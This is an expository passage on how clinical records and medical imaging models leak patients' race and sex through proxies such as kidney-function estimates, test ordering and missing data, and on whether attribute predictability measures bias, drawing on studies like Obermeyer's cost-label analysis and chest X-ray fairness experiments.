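Suppose a developer deletes the race field but keeps creatinine, age, sex and the reported estimate of kidney function. The record of a 65-year-old man has a creatinine of 1.3 and an estimate of 66. Without the race factor, the 2009 formula gives 57. Dividing 66 by 57 gives 1.16, which matches the formula's factor for Black patients, so the laboratory must have applied it. Rounding to whole numbers can obscure a 16% difference only when the estimate is very low.

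A ranking of single features would probably miss this proxy because it combines several features. An attribute classifier has to approximate the formula from examples. This is easier if the researcher takes logarithms, because the race factor then adds a constant of about 0.15. Recalculating the estimates is a more reliable test of whether they reveal race.

The estimate can reveal the race that was on file when the laboratory calculated it, even if someone has since corrected the field. But the American Kidney Fund explains that some reports listed one estimate for Black patients and another for everyone else, because the laboratory might not know the patient's race. If the dataset includes both estimates for every patient, they carry no extra information about race, but if a clinician or a program kept only the one that applied, that choice reveals the race on file.

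The 2021 formula still includes sex. *Approach to Interpreting Common Laboratory Pathology Tests in Transgender Individuals* describes a 68-year-old trans woman with a creatinine of 1.23, whose estimated kidney function would be 45 if the laboratory classed her as female and 60 if it classed her as male. These figures match the 2009 formula. The 2021 formula would give 48 and 64, so the two classifications are still easy to tell apart.

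### Older kidney estimates and their correction

Kidney function estimates that include race continued to appear in new records after 2021. The American Medical Association's *Replacing the faulty formula that led to inequity in kidney care* reports that 30.3 percent of laboratories responding to a March 2022 survey had adopted the new equations. A dataset covering these years can therefore contain estimates from both formulas. Older records may also contain results from the earlier MDRD formula, which multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.212. NIDDK keeps the old formulas available so that clinicians can interpret earlier results, and advises them to use a single equation when following a patient's kidney function over time.

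Waiting-time corrections for kidney transplant candidates have created a new proxy for race, because only candidates registered as Black or African American are eligible for them. Estimates of kidney function that included race made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than those of other patients with the same creatinine level, which could delay their place on the waiting list. Poff (2025) reports in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* that the US transplant network barred these estimates in July 2022. Since January 2023, it has also required transplant programmes to look for affected candidates and request corrections to their waiting time.

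HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* reports that 21,119 candidates had their wait times modified between January 2023 and June 2025. A field marking these modifications would reveal the candidates' recorded race almost with certainty. The policy is meant to undo a disadvantage, so a strong proxy is not necessarily a sign of continuing mistreatment.

### Decisions about testing, treatment and wording

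The record shows which tests clinicians chose to order. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) studied emergency visits by Black and White patients at hospitals in Boston and Michigan, matched exactly on age, sex, main complaint and triage score (a nurse's rating of urgency). The matched Boston data contained 94,320 visits, with the following testing rates.

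| Test | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Troponin | 17.2% | 19.3% |

Black patients were less likely to get the first three tests but more likely to get troponin, a test for heart damage. The differences in Michigan were similar. A classifier can use a difference in either direction, but differences this small reveal very little about race. Predicting race only from whether a patient had a blood count would give an AUC of 0.51.

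Without matching, the rates for a blood count in Boston were 69.6 and 60.5 percent, which would give an AUC of 0.55. Most of that gap came from differences in age, complaints and the other matched variables. The unmatched figure is more relevant to proxy leakage because a clinical model learns from unmatched records, though the matched one is more useful for testing whether doctors treat similar patients differently.

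Even a difference between similar patients does not show which group received the right care. Ellenbogen, Weygandt and colleagues (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions*, analysed about 3.7 million emergency visits for complaints such as chest pain and fainting. Black patients were less likely than White patients to get related tests. Since all these patients went home with fairly nonspecific diagnoses, the researchers suggest that White patients may have had more unnecessary tests.

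Treatment decisions also differ between groups. In Chang and colleagues' matched Boston data, the hospital admitted White patients after 37.7 percent of visits and Black patients after 35.0 percent. Clinicians' word choices can differ too, as Adam and colleagues found in nursing notes. Velichkovska and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sun, Oliwa and Peek in which Black patients were 2.5 times as likely as White patients to have a negative description in their records.

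### Missing data as a signal

When nobody orders a test, the missing result can be as informative as a recorded one. For example, suppose 200 of 500 women in a dataset had a pregnancy test, 10 of them with a positive result, and none of the 500 men had one. Having a positive result identifies 10 patients as women and has 0.01 bits of mutual information with gender, while having any result identifies 200 women and has 0.24 bits.

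Gaps in clinical records are common and informative. The review *Discovery of data quality issues in electronic health records* reports that some variables in the Boston intensive care data were missing more than 80 percent of the time. Over 40 percent of the predictors that feature selection picked were indicators of missing data. The gaps became more informative on the second and third days of a stay, when clinicians ordered tests more selectively. The review also reports that White patients had their blood pressure and oxygen checked more often than Black and Hispanic patients.

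Data can be missing for reasons that involve the protected attribute. For the 68-year-old trans woman, the laboratory had not reported an estimate of kidney function for 18 months because it could not calculate one without a male or female marker on the request form.

Developers often fill in missing test results with normal values, assuming that a doctor who expected an abnormal result would have ordered the test. *Potential source of bias in AI models*, a paper on lactate tests in patients with sepsis, warns that this practice probably introduces bias. It also cites a review of 107 prediction tools based on health records, 49 of which did not account for missing data.

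Filling the gaps can leave the signal in place. If every missing lactate value becomes exactly 1.0, a decision tree can learn that 1.0 usually means nobody measured it. Filling can also distort the outcome. Chang and colleagues point out that many models define a condition such as sepsis partly by test results and count untested patients as healthy. If Black patients get fewer blood cultures, a model may learn that they have fewer serious infections.

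Missing ethnicity data also affects the test for proxies. In *Handling Missing Race and Ethnicity in an EHR-Based Study*, children with a recorded race or ethnicity differed significantly from those without. An AUC calculated from records that include ethnicity may therefore not apply to the rest.

### Social conditions

Where people live, what work they do and how they pay for care affect their records. In the United States these conditions vary with ethnicity, so insurance, preferred language and postal code can act as proxies for it even if every clinician treats every patient alike. *Handling Missing Race and Ethnicity in an EHR-Based Study* used this connection to fill in missing ethnicity, combining children's own data with measures of their neighbourhoods.

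Differences in exposure to disease can also reveal race. Perets and colleagues cite evidence that the risk of HIV differs between Black and White men even after researchers account for other variables. An HIV diagnosis is therefore a clue to race, even if biology doesn't explain the link.

Poverty also affects how complete a record is. *Bias in medical AI* reports that patients with low socioeconomic status receive fewer diagnostic tests for some chronic diseases and more often use several institutions, whose record systems may not share data. It gives the example of a model that uses past heart failure to help rank emergency patients for beds. If a patient's heart failure appears only in another hospital's records, the model treats the patient as never having had it and gives too low a risk score.

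### Why the source matters

Sources that need very different responses can produce the same AUC. A yes-or-no feature that applies to 40 percent of one group and 20 percent of another gives an AUC of 0.60, whatever the reason for the difference.

| Feature | Reason for the difference | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen reading of 99% or more | The device reads too high on darker skin | Correct the readings or replace the device |
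| Low haemoglobin | Women have less haemoglobin on average | Keep the value and interpret it with sex in mind |
| Blood culture taken | Doctors order the test more readily for one group | Change the ordering, and stop counting untested patients as healthy |

Deleting all three features would discard useful information about anaemia, and it would leave the oximeter's error and the difference in testing uncorrected for everyone who relies on the record.

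A single feature can also have several sources. A blood pressure reading depends on the patient's body, the cuff, earlier treatment and perhaps years of living conditions. A classifier that predicts gender or ethnicity cannot separate these influences. To do that, researchers need additional evidence, such as readings from a second device, a matched comparison or an experiment.

Removing a known source of demographic information can also affect accuracy. The 2021 kidney formula calculates new estimates without race, but NIDDK's *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy* notes that it may underestimate kidney function in Black patients and overestimate it in others. The difference in error between the groups may therefore be larger than with the 2009 formula, although the new estimate contains less information about race.

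## Can predictability serve as a measure of bias?

An attribute classifier's score would be a convenient measure of bias, because researchers can calculate it before anyone has built a clinical model. The score sets a limit on one kind of bias, a difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions. But it is a poor guide to whether a particular model has that bias or whether patients get the care they need.

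### What low predictability rules out

Suppose the remaining features carry no information about gender at all. A clinical model that receives only these features then has to flag women and men at the same rate. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, which says that no calculation on a set of data can add information that the data lacked. If X stands for the features, S for gender and Ŷ for the model's prediction, then

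I(Ŷ;S) ≤ I(X;S)

The right side is zero and mutual information is never negative, so the left side is also zero, which means the prediction is independent of gender. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (2019) gives this proof, which covers every current or future model that has no other source of information about gender.

Real records nearly always contain some information about gender. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, point out that the inequality alone does not limit the gap in that case, because it compares amounts of information and not rates of positive predictions. They prove that a limit on the information does limit the gap. For two groups of equal size, a gap of Δ requires at least

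1 − h((1 + Δ)/2)

bits of mutual information, where h(p) is the entropy of an attribute whose two values have shares p and 1 − p.

In the invented dataset of 500 women and 500 men, haemoglobin has 0.067 bits of mutual information with gender. A model that uses only haemoglobin can therefore flag women and men at rates that differ by at most about 30 percentage points. If it flags everyone with a low value, it flags 60 percent of the women and 30 percent of the men, which is about the largest gap possible. For the pregnancy code, the formula gives a limit of 17 points, but the true maximum is 4 because only 4 percent of the women have the code.

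The largest gap that any model could produce between the two groups can be calculated exactly from the balanced error, which is the average of the groups' error rates, or 1 minus the balanced accuracy. Guessing gives a balanced error of 0.5. Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020), in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, treat attribute classifiers and outcome models as the same kind of function, since both turn features into a yes or a no. The largest gap is therefore 1 − 2e, where e is the lowest balanced error that any attribute classifier could achieve. Predicting gender from haemoglobin misclassifies 40 percent of the women and 30 percent of the men, so e is 0.35 and the maximum gap is 30 points. For the pregnancy code, e is 0.48 and the maximum gap is 4 points.

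### Feldman's bound

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, apply this reasoning to a rule of thumb from US employment law. Under the 80 percent rule, a selection process has a disparate impact if one group's selection rate is at most 80 percent of the other's. (Disparate impact is not automatically illegal, since an employer can argue that the process is necessary for the business.)

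Let b be the selection rate of the disadvantaged group and a the rate of the other group. Now use the decision itself to guess who belongs to which group, by assuming that everyone selected is from the advantaged group and everyone else is from the disadvantaged one. This guess is wrong for a share b of the disadvantaged group and a share 1 − a of the advantaged group, so its balanced error is

(b + 1 − a)/2 = 1/2 − (a − b)/2

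If b is at most 80 percent of a, then a is at least 1.25b, and a − b is at least b/4. The balanced error is therefore at most

1/2 − b/8

For b = 0.4, the threshold is 0.45. If the best attribute classifier has a balanced error above 0.45, no model that selects 40 percent of the disadvantaged group can violate the 80 percent rule. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) extends the result to other ratios.

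Feldman and colleagues turned the bound into a test. They train a classifier to predict the protected attribute with the lowest possible balanced error, and certify the dataset if the error is above the threshold. They tried the test on original and altered versions of three datasets, including the promotion exam results of 118 firefighters and the UCI Adult data. None of the certified versions showed a disparate impact with the three classifiers they used.

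The test is less useful when few people are selected. If a hospital programme admits 3 percent of the disadvantaged group, the threshold is 0.496, and distinguishing that from 0.5 would take a very large sample. The rule uses the ratio of the two groups' selection rates, but predictability depends on the difference between them. A programme that admits 2 percent of one group and 10 percent of the other has a ratio of 0.2, far below the limit, yet its decisions predict group membership with a balanced error of 0.46.

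A certificate also requires the best possible attribute classifier, and researchers can only try some. Feldman and colleagues note that a better classifier makes the test more sensitive. Gitiaux and Rangwala prove that, in the worst case, unaltered numeric features can determine the group completely while every classifier trained on a limited sample does no better than chance. This could happen if each exact value belonged to one gender but neighbouring values followed no pattern, because new patients would have values that never occurred in training. Real clinical measurements are rarely so irregular. Still, a failed prediction is evidence that the features contain little usable information, but it doesn't prove that they contain none.

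### Why high predictability does not show that a model is biased

Feldman and colleagues state their theorem as an "if and only if". The second half is that, when an attribute is predictable, someone could build a biased model, for instance by predicting each patient's group and selecting everyone predicted to be in the favoured one. This does not imply that the model a hospital actually uses is biased.

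Suppose 450 of 500 women and 5 of 500 men have a code for a gynaecological examination, the 5 men presumably by mistake. Guessing gender from the code gives a balanced error of 0.055, so the shares of women and men that a model flags could differ by up to 89 percentage points. A model that predicts recovery from a broken wrist receives this code along with age and type of fracture, which have the same distribution for women and men in this dataset. Training gives the code a weight of zero, and the model flags 30 percent of each group, so the gap is zero even though gender can be predicted almost perfectly from the model's inputs.

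In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz warns that auditors could go "proxy fishing", because there are so many measures of association that almost any feature will count as a proxy by one of them. He suggests prioritizing the strongest proxies or those with other evidence of a problem, such as an effect on the model's output.

### How equal selection can leave needs unmet

A model can serve one group worse than another even with no proxy leakage. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 patients, and 400 patients in the first group and 200 in the second need extra care. A model whose features carry no information about group membership has to select the same share of each group, for example 300 patients from each.

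| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in need | 400 | 200 |
| Patients selected | 300 | 300 |
| Patients in need selected, at best | 300 (75%) | 200 (100%) |
| Patients in need missed, at best | 100 | 0 |
| Patients selected without need, at best | 0 | 100 |

The model satisfies demographic parity but fails equal opportunity by 25 percentage points. The same 600 places would have covered everyone in need if the model had been able to select 400 patients from the first group and 200 from the second.

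A different selection rate would not solve the problem. Selecting 200 from each group misses 200 patients in need, and selecting 400 from each gives 200 places to patients who don't need them. Any equal number in between also produces at least 200 errors. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) proves more generally that equal treatment of this kind forces a minimum level of error whenever outcome rates differ between groups, even if a perfect classifier exists. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) likewise finds that allowing some leakage can make the data more useful for the task.

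The argument assumes that the difference in need is real. If doctors had overlooked half of the cases in the second group, the true number of cases in that group would also be 400, and a model that selected patients in proportion to recorded need would repeat the doctors' mistake. Equal selection would then be closer to what patients need. Distinguishing a real difference from missed cases requires evidence about the recorded outcome, which an attribute classifier does not use.

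### Label bias in an algorithm without race

The best-known case of a misleading outcome in American health care involved an algorithm that did not receive race as an input. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial product that selects patients for extra support, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

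The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm calculated a risk score from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

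At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. These differences arose because the algorithm predicted the cost of care instead of illness. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Using cost as a measure of need therefore introduced label bias, even though the score predicted cost about equally accurately for both groups.

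Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a selection in which Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

Removing every proxy for race would not have achieved this. If the features had contained no information about race, Black patients would have made up the same share of those selected as of the data, 11.9 percent, which is lower than the 17.7 percent under the biased algorithm. The algorithm selected Black patients about 1.6 times as often as White patients, so the 80 percent rule would not have revealed that Black patients were at a disadvantage. They were so much sicker on average that even this higher rate was too low.

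The researchers also trained three new models on the same kind of data, again without race. The models differed only in the outcome they predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 percent.

| Predicted outcome | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
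| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

An attribute classifier would have given the same result for all three models, because they had the same inputs. Yet the share of Black patients in the top group was almost twice as high with the last model as with the first. A test of the features cannot detect a difference that comes entirely from the choice of outcome.

Predicting cost made some sense, since one aim of the programme was to save money. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that such programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, so avoidable costs or chronic conditions are plausible alternatives. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a combination of health and cost cut this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758,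 without removing any proxies.

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) draws on work by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst to describe five ways a system can discriminate unintentionally: the choice of outcome, biased labels in the training data, biased data collection, the selection of features, and proxies. An attribute classifier directly tests only for proxies.

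### What else affects the score

The score also varies with researchers' choices, even when doctors and nurses have not become more biased. Using different methods and categories, Adam and colleagues predicted race from nursing notes much better than Boag and colleagues had at the same Boston hospital.

Genuine medical differences also raise the score. If a hospital finds and records cases of sickle cell disease that it had previously missed, race becomes easier to predict from its records, even though the patients get better care. A lower score is therefore not always an improvement, and ranking hospitals by how well their records predict race would partly rank them by which diseases their patients have.

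Predictability measures privacy more directly than it measures bias. EU data protection law gives extra protection to data "revealing racial or ethnic origin". According to *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act* (Papageorgiou, 2024), the European Court of Justice includes data from which someone could infer this information. The court has set no minimum accuracy for such inferences, although some legal scholars want them to be reliable. This question matters less for clinical records, because the same law already protects all health data.

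### Causal definitions of proxy discrimination

Since an association between a feature and a protected attribute is not enough to establish discrimination, some researchers define proxy discrimination by cause and effect. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, ask what would happen to a model's output R if someone changed the proxy P. The model is free of proxy discrimination if

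P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

for all values p and p′. The expression do(P = p) means setting the proxy to p from outside. This differs from looking at patients who already have that value, because they may differ from other patients in many other ways.

Suppose a model calculates a priority score for pain treatment from a patient's preferred language and the number of times the nursing notes mention pain. Nurses without an interpreter record pain less often, so the notes of a patient who prefers Spanish contain two fewer mentions on average than they would if the patient preferred English. The model adds 3 points to the score for each mention.

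Deleting the language field does not solve the problem, because the shorter notes still lower the score by 2 × 3 = 6 points. If the model keeps the field and adds 6 points for Spanish, the two effects cancel out on average. In Kilbertus and colleagues' linear version, the condition is

λₚ + λₓβ = 0

where λₚ is the weight on the proxy, λₓ the weight on the other feature, and β the proxy's effect on that feature. Here β is −2, λₓ is 3, and λₚ has to be 6. Deleting the proxy is enough only if it does not influence any other feature. The corrected model uses language, from which an attribute classifier could still predict ethnicity, so it would look no better in a test of predictability.

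Under this definition, ethnicity can still influence the score in ways that do not involve the chosen proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues also propose a stricter definition, which counts every causal path from the protected attribute to the output as discrimination unless it passes through a "resolving variable", one whose influence is acceptable. Their example is the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted a smaller share of women than of men because women applied to more competitive departments. Within departments, women had a slightly higher chance of admission. Whether the university discriminated depends on whether choice of department counts as a resolving variable. For a model that predicts anaemia, haemoglobin would be a natural candidate for a resolving variable.

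Under the stricter definition, better statistics cannot turn predictability into a measure of bias. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that two causal structures can produce exactly the same data even though only one involves discrimination. No criterion that uses only the data, including mutual information, the AUC and demographic parity, can always tell them apart.

According to Weerts and colleagues, the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination more narrowly, counting only features that are useful because of their link with the protected attribute. For example, an insurer might predict poor health from membership of a patient support group, when membership is informative only because it reveals a mutation in HTT, the gene involved in Huntington's disease. Haemoglobin would not be a proxy in this sense for a model that predicts anaemia, since low haemoglobin defines the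 condition. Tschantz compares several such definitions and concludes that none is the single correct one and that they reflect a group of related concerns.

### What causal definitions require

A researcher can answer some causal questions with access to the model alone, for example by changing the language field in a patient's record, running the model again and seeing how the score changes. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) extends this approach to the intermediate steps of a calculation, looking for steps that are associated with the protected attribute and also influence the output. It also notes that eliminating disparate impact does not eliminate the use of proxies.

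But changing one field misses its effects on other fields. In the pain example, switching the language from Spanish to English doesn't change the shorter notes. To include that effect, the researcher needs a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) identifies the graph as the main requirement of Kilbertus and colleagues' definitions, whose results depend on its accuracy. Nobody has a complete and reliable graph for a clinical record with more than a thousand features. A practical analysis would have to focus on a few features whose causes are fairly well understood, such as pulse-oximeter readings.

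Claims about individuals are even harder to verify. Counterfactual fairness, for example, requires that a patient would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to another group. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) explains that two causal models can predict the same results for every experiment but still differ on what would have happened to a particular person.

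Experiments can answer part of the question. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, suggest showing clinicians two patient profiles that are identical except for the names, which are associated with different ethnic groups. If the treatment recommendations differ, the name caused the difference. If they are the same, ethnicity may still influence recommendations through other features, few of which are as easy to change as a name.

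## Do models that encode gender or ethnicity treat groups less equally?

Many models that encode a protected attribute also have fairness gaps, but some encode gender almost perfectly and still detect disease about equally well in women and men. Most researchers who measured both encoding and fairness in the same models used medical images. The main experiments with tabular data used census, credit and crime statistics instead of clinical records.

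### False labels and strong proxies

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested how proxies interact with label bias in eight combinations of a dataset and a protected attribute, six with tabular data and two with medical images. They measured proxy strength by the AUC of a classifier that predicts the protected attribute, and defined the fairness gap as the difference between two groups in the share of positive cases that a model detects.

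They then added label bias to the training data by changing some or all of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. In the chest X-rays, for example, they relabeled women with a disease as healthy, as if their doctors had missed it. They kept the original labels in the test data, because a model that repeats false labels looks accurate if the test labels are false too.

| Data and protected attribute | AUC for the attribute | Gap, original labels | Gap, 20% of labels flipped | Gap, all labels flipped |
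|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, gender | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Income (UCI Adult), marital status | 0.989 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Crime rates of US communities, ethnicity | 0.985 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Income (UCI Adult), gender | 0.935 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Skin images, skin type | 0.895 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| German credit, age | 0.794 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Reoffending (Compas), race | 0.694 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
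| Employment (Folktables), race | 0.682 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

False labels generally did more harm where the proxies were stronger. In the chest X-rays, the gap rose from 1 to 48 percentage points. In Folktables, a collection of US census survey data, it rose only from 5 to 9 points, an increase that was not statistically significant.

A model can treat women differently only if it can tell which patients are women. Suppose 80 percent of patients with a certain sign on their X-ray have a disease, half of these patients are women, and the training data labels all the women as healthy. A model that can recognise gender learns a risk of 80 percent for men with the sign and zero for women. With a cut-off of 50 percent, it detects the disease in the men but not in the women. A model that cannot recognise gender learns a risk of 40 percent for everyone and misses every case, so its fairness gap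 is zero even though it is the worse model.

Weak proxies can therefore spread the harm across both groups instead of preventing it. Ceccon and colleagues observed this in Folktables, COMPAS and the German credit data, where false labels for the disadvantaged group also lowered the detection rate for the other group.

Strong proxies did not always come with a large gap. With the original labels, gender was almost perfectly predictable from the chest X-rays, yet the gap was only 1 point. Compas had weak proxies but a gap of 17 points, which shrank slightly after all the labels had changed. The gaps for marital status and crime rates exceeded 30 points before any labels were flipped. In both datasets, the groups' recorded outcomes differ widely. For example, 45 percent of married people and 7 percent of the others earned more than $50,000.

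The datasets differ in more than the strength of their proxies. Women made up 46 percent of the X-ray data, but the disadvantaged group made up only 11 percent of Folktables, so flipping that group's labels changed a smaller share of the data.

Ceccon and colleagues avoided this problem by weakening the proxies within a single dataset. They removed the feature most closely correlated with the attribute, retrained the models and repeated this until the attribute classifier was no better than guessing. As the proxies weakened, false labels widened the gap less. The effect was clearer for gender in the Adult data than for race in Folktables, where the proxies were already weak. This is better evidence that proxies amplify label bias, although removing features also removes information about the outcome.

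False labels widened the gap more than missing data did. When the researchers left women out of the X-ray training data entirely, the gap rose only to 6 points.

### Encoding and fairness gaps in medical images

Image models can encode race, which radiologists generally consider almost impossible to recognise in a scan. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) predicted self-reported race with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 from X-rays and 0.81 from mammograms. Predicting race from age, sex, disease and body build together gave an AUC of 0.65, so these characteristics do not explain most of the result.

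In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) investigated whether models that encode more demographic information have larger fairness gaps. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC records. Each model was trained either to detect one of three conditions or to recognise images with no abnormality, labelled "no finding". To measure encoding, the researchers kept each model's internal values fixed and trained a logistic regression to predict the patient's group from them. The fairness gap was the difference between groups in the share of ill patients the model missed.

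| Label | Protected attribute | Correlation between encoding and gap |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race combined | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

These correlations are strong, but they do not show that encoding causes the gaps. The models differed in their training settings, and a setting such as the learning rate could affect both encoding and fairness.

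A comparison with doctors has the same limitation. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* that CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and their written reports, had larger gaps between demographic groups in missed diagnoses than three radiologists. It also predicted race much better than the radiologists, whose guesses were slightly better than chance. The researchers suggest that encoding could explain the gaps. But the radiologists could also recognise sex fairly well, and their gap between women and men in missed diagnoses of an enlarged central chest region was still smaller than the model's.

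### Whether a model uses encoded race

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) questioned the usual test for encoding, in which researchers train a new final layer to predict race from a disease model's internal values. On X-rays from Stanford, this test distinguished Black patients from the others with an AUC of 0.78.

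The AUC was also 0.78 when Glocker and colleagues replaced the disease model with a network trained only on everyday photographs. A network with random weights still gave an AUC of 0.67. Neither network had learned anything from X-rays, so the new final layer must have picked up clues that remain after almost any processing of the image. A high AUC therefore does not show that training a model to detect disease taught it to recognise race, or that the model uses race to detect disease.

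They also examined whether fairness gaps come from the model or from differences between the patients. Earlier researchers had found that X-ray models wrongly classify Black patients as healthy more often than White patients. But the Black patients in the Stanford data were 5 to 8 years younger on average than the White and Asian patients, and the disease model tended to give younger patients scores closer to "no finding".

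Differences in age can produce a racial gap in how often a model misses disease. Suppose a model misses disease in 30 percent of younger ill patients and 10 percent of older ones, whatever their race. If 60 percent of the ill Black patients and 30 percent of the ill White patients are younger, the model misses disease in 22 percent of the ill Black patients and 16 percent of the ill White patients. This gap of 6 percentage points comes entirely from the difference in age.

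Test-set resampling removes such differences. The researcher draws patients at random from the test data, allowing repeats, so that each racial group has the same size, age profile and share of patients with the disease. In the invented example, the gap would disappear because both groups would have the same mix of younger and older patients. The table shows the results for Glocker and colleagues' data.

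| Measure | Hospital | White, original | Black, original | White, resampled | Black, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-rays labelled "no finding" | Stanford | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| Abnormal X-rays labelled "no finding" | Boston | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Fluid around the lungs detected | Stanford | 77% | 71% | 78% | 72% |
| Fluid around the lungs detected | Boston | 84% | 79% | 85% | 80% |

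Resampling nearly eliminated the gap for "no finding" but did not change the gap for fluid around the lungs. The "no finding" gap therefore seems to come mostly from differences between the patients. The results of a model trained at Stanford also support this explanation, because its error rates for "no finding" in Boston, 19 and 25 percent, were the same as those of the model trained in Boston.

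The original figures still describe how the model would perform in the hospital, where it would wrongly clear more Black patients. The resampled figures show whether the model treats groups alike when they have the same ages and disease rates. Resampling also cannot correct wrong diagnoses in the test data. If doctors missed a disease more often in one group, both sets of figures would be misleading.

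Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that their models used race, although they could not rule out weak effects. They also could not explain the remaining gap for fluid around the lungs.

Their results do not refute the correlations that Yang and colleagues found. Models for the same label were tested on the same patients, so differences between the patients alone cannot explain why some models had larger gaps than others. But a model that relies more on age will also have a larger racial gap if Black patients are younger, as they were in the Boston data. The correlation for race could therefore partly reflect the models' use of age.

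### Changing what a model encodes

A more direct test is to change how much a model encodes and see whether the fairness gap changes. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) did this in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* by having a disease model also estimate the patient's age. Depending on the setting, training rewarded accurate age estimates, which made the model encode more about age, or penalised them, which made it encode less. The researchers trained 125 models at 25 settings to detect fluid around the lungs.

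In the original data, models that encoded more about age were slightly less fair, with a correlation of 0.22. The researchers then removed some patients from the training data so that those with the disease were on average 11 years older than those without it, and the correlation rose to 0.67. When they balanced the ages instead, there was no significant correlation.

Models that encoded age equally well could differ greatly in fairness, which a test of encoding alone would have missed. Among models that predicted age with an average error of about nine years, performance varied by 1.6 percent per decade of patients' age after training on the balanced data and by 47 percent after training on the biased data.

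Brown and colleagues also found that models for detecting an enlarged heart tended to be less fair the more they encoded race (a correlation of 0.47). But in a skin model that was worse at detecting acne in older patients, changing how much it encoded age had no systematic effect on the gap, so something else must have caused most of it.

This design gives stronger evidence about cause than comparing existing models does, because the researchers set the amount of encoding themselves. The evidence is still imperfect, because suppressing age can also suppress medically useful information. In the original data, the models that encoded less about age were also less accurate.

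Other researchers remove demographic information after a network has processed the images. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari erased sex, race and age together from the numerical summaries produced by two image networks, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO. They used LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which removes the information a linear classifier could use to predict them. They then trained small neural networks on the summaries to detect disease. The table shows how much more often these classifiers misclassified ill patients as healthy in one group than in another.

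| Comparison | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 and 60 to 80 | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0.136 | 0.101 |
| 40 to 60 and 60 to 80 | 0.086 | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.051 |
| Black and White | 0.095 | 0.044 | 0.106 | 0.096 |

The gaps between age groups narrowed, but the results for race are uncertain. The racial gap halved with BiomedCLIP, though the confidence interval for the change included zero, and it hardly changed with RAD-DINO. Sex is another case of strong encoding without a noticeable fairness gap. A linear classifier could predict it almost perfectly from the original RAD-DINO summaries, yet the gap between women and men was close to zero before and after.

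Erasing all three attributes at once makes it impossible to tell which of them mattered. For example, a change in the racial gap could come from removing information about age. The confidence intervals are also rough, because they are based on three repetitions.

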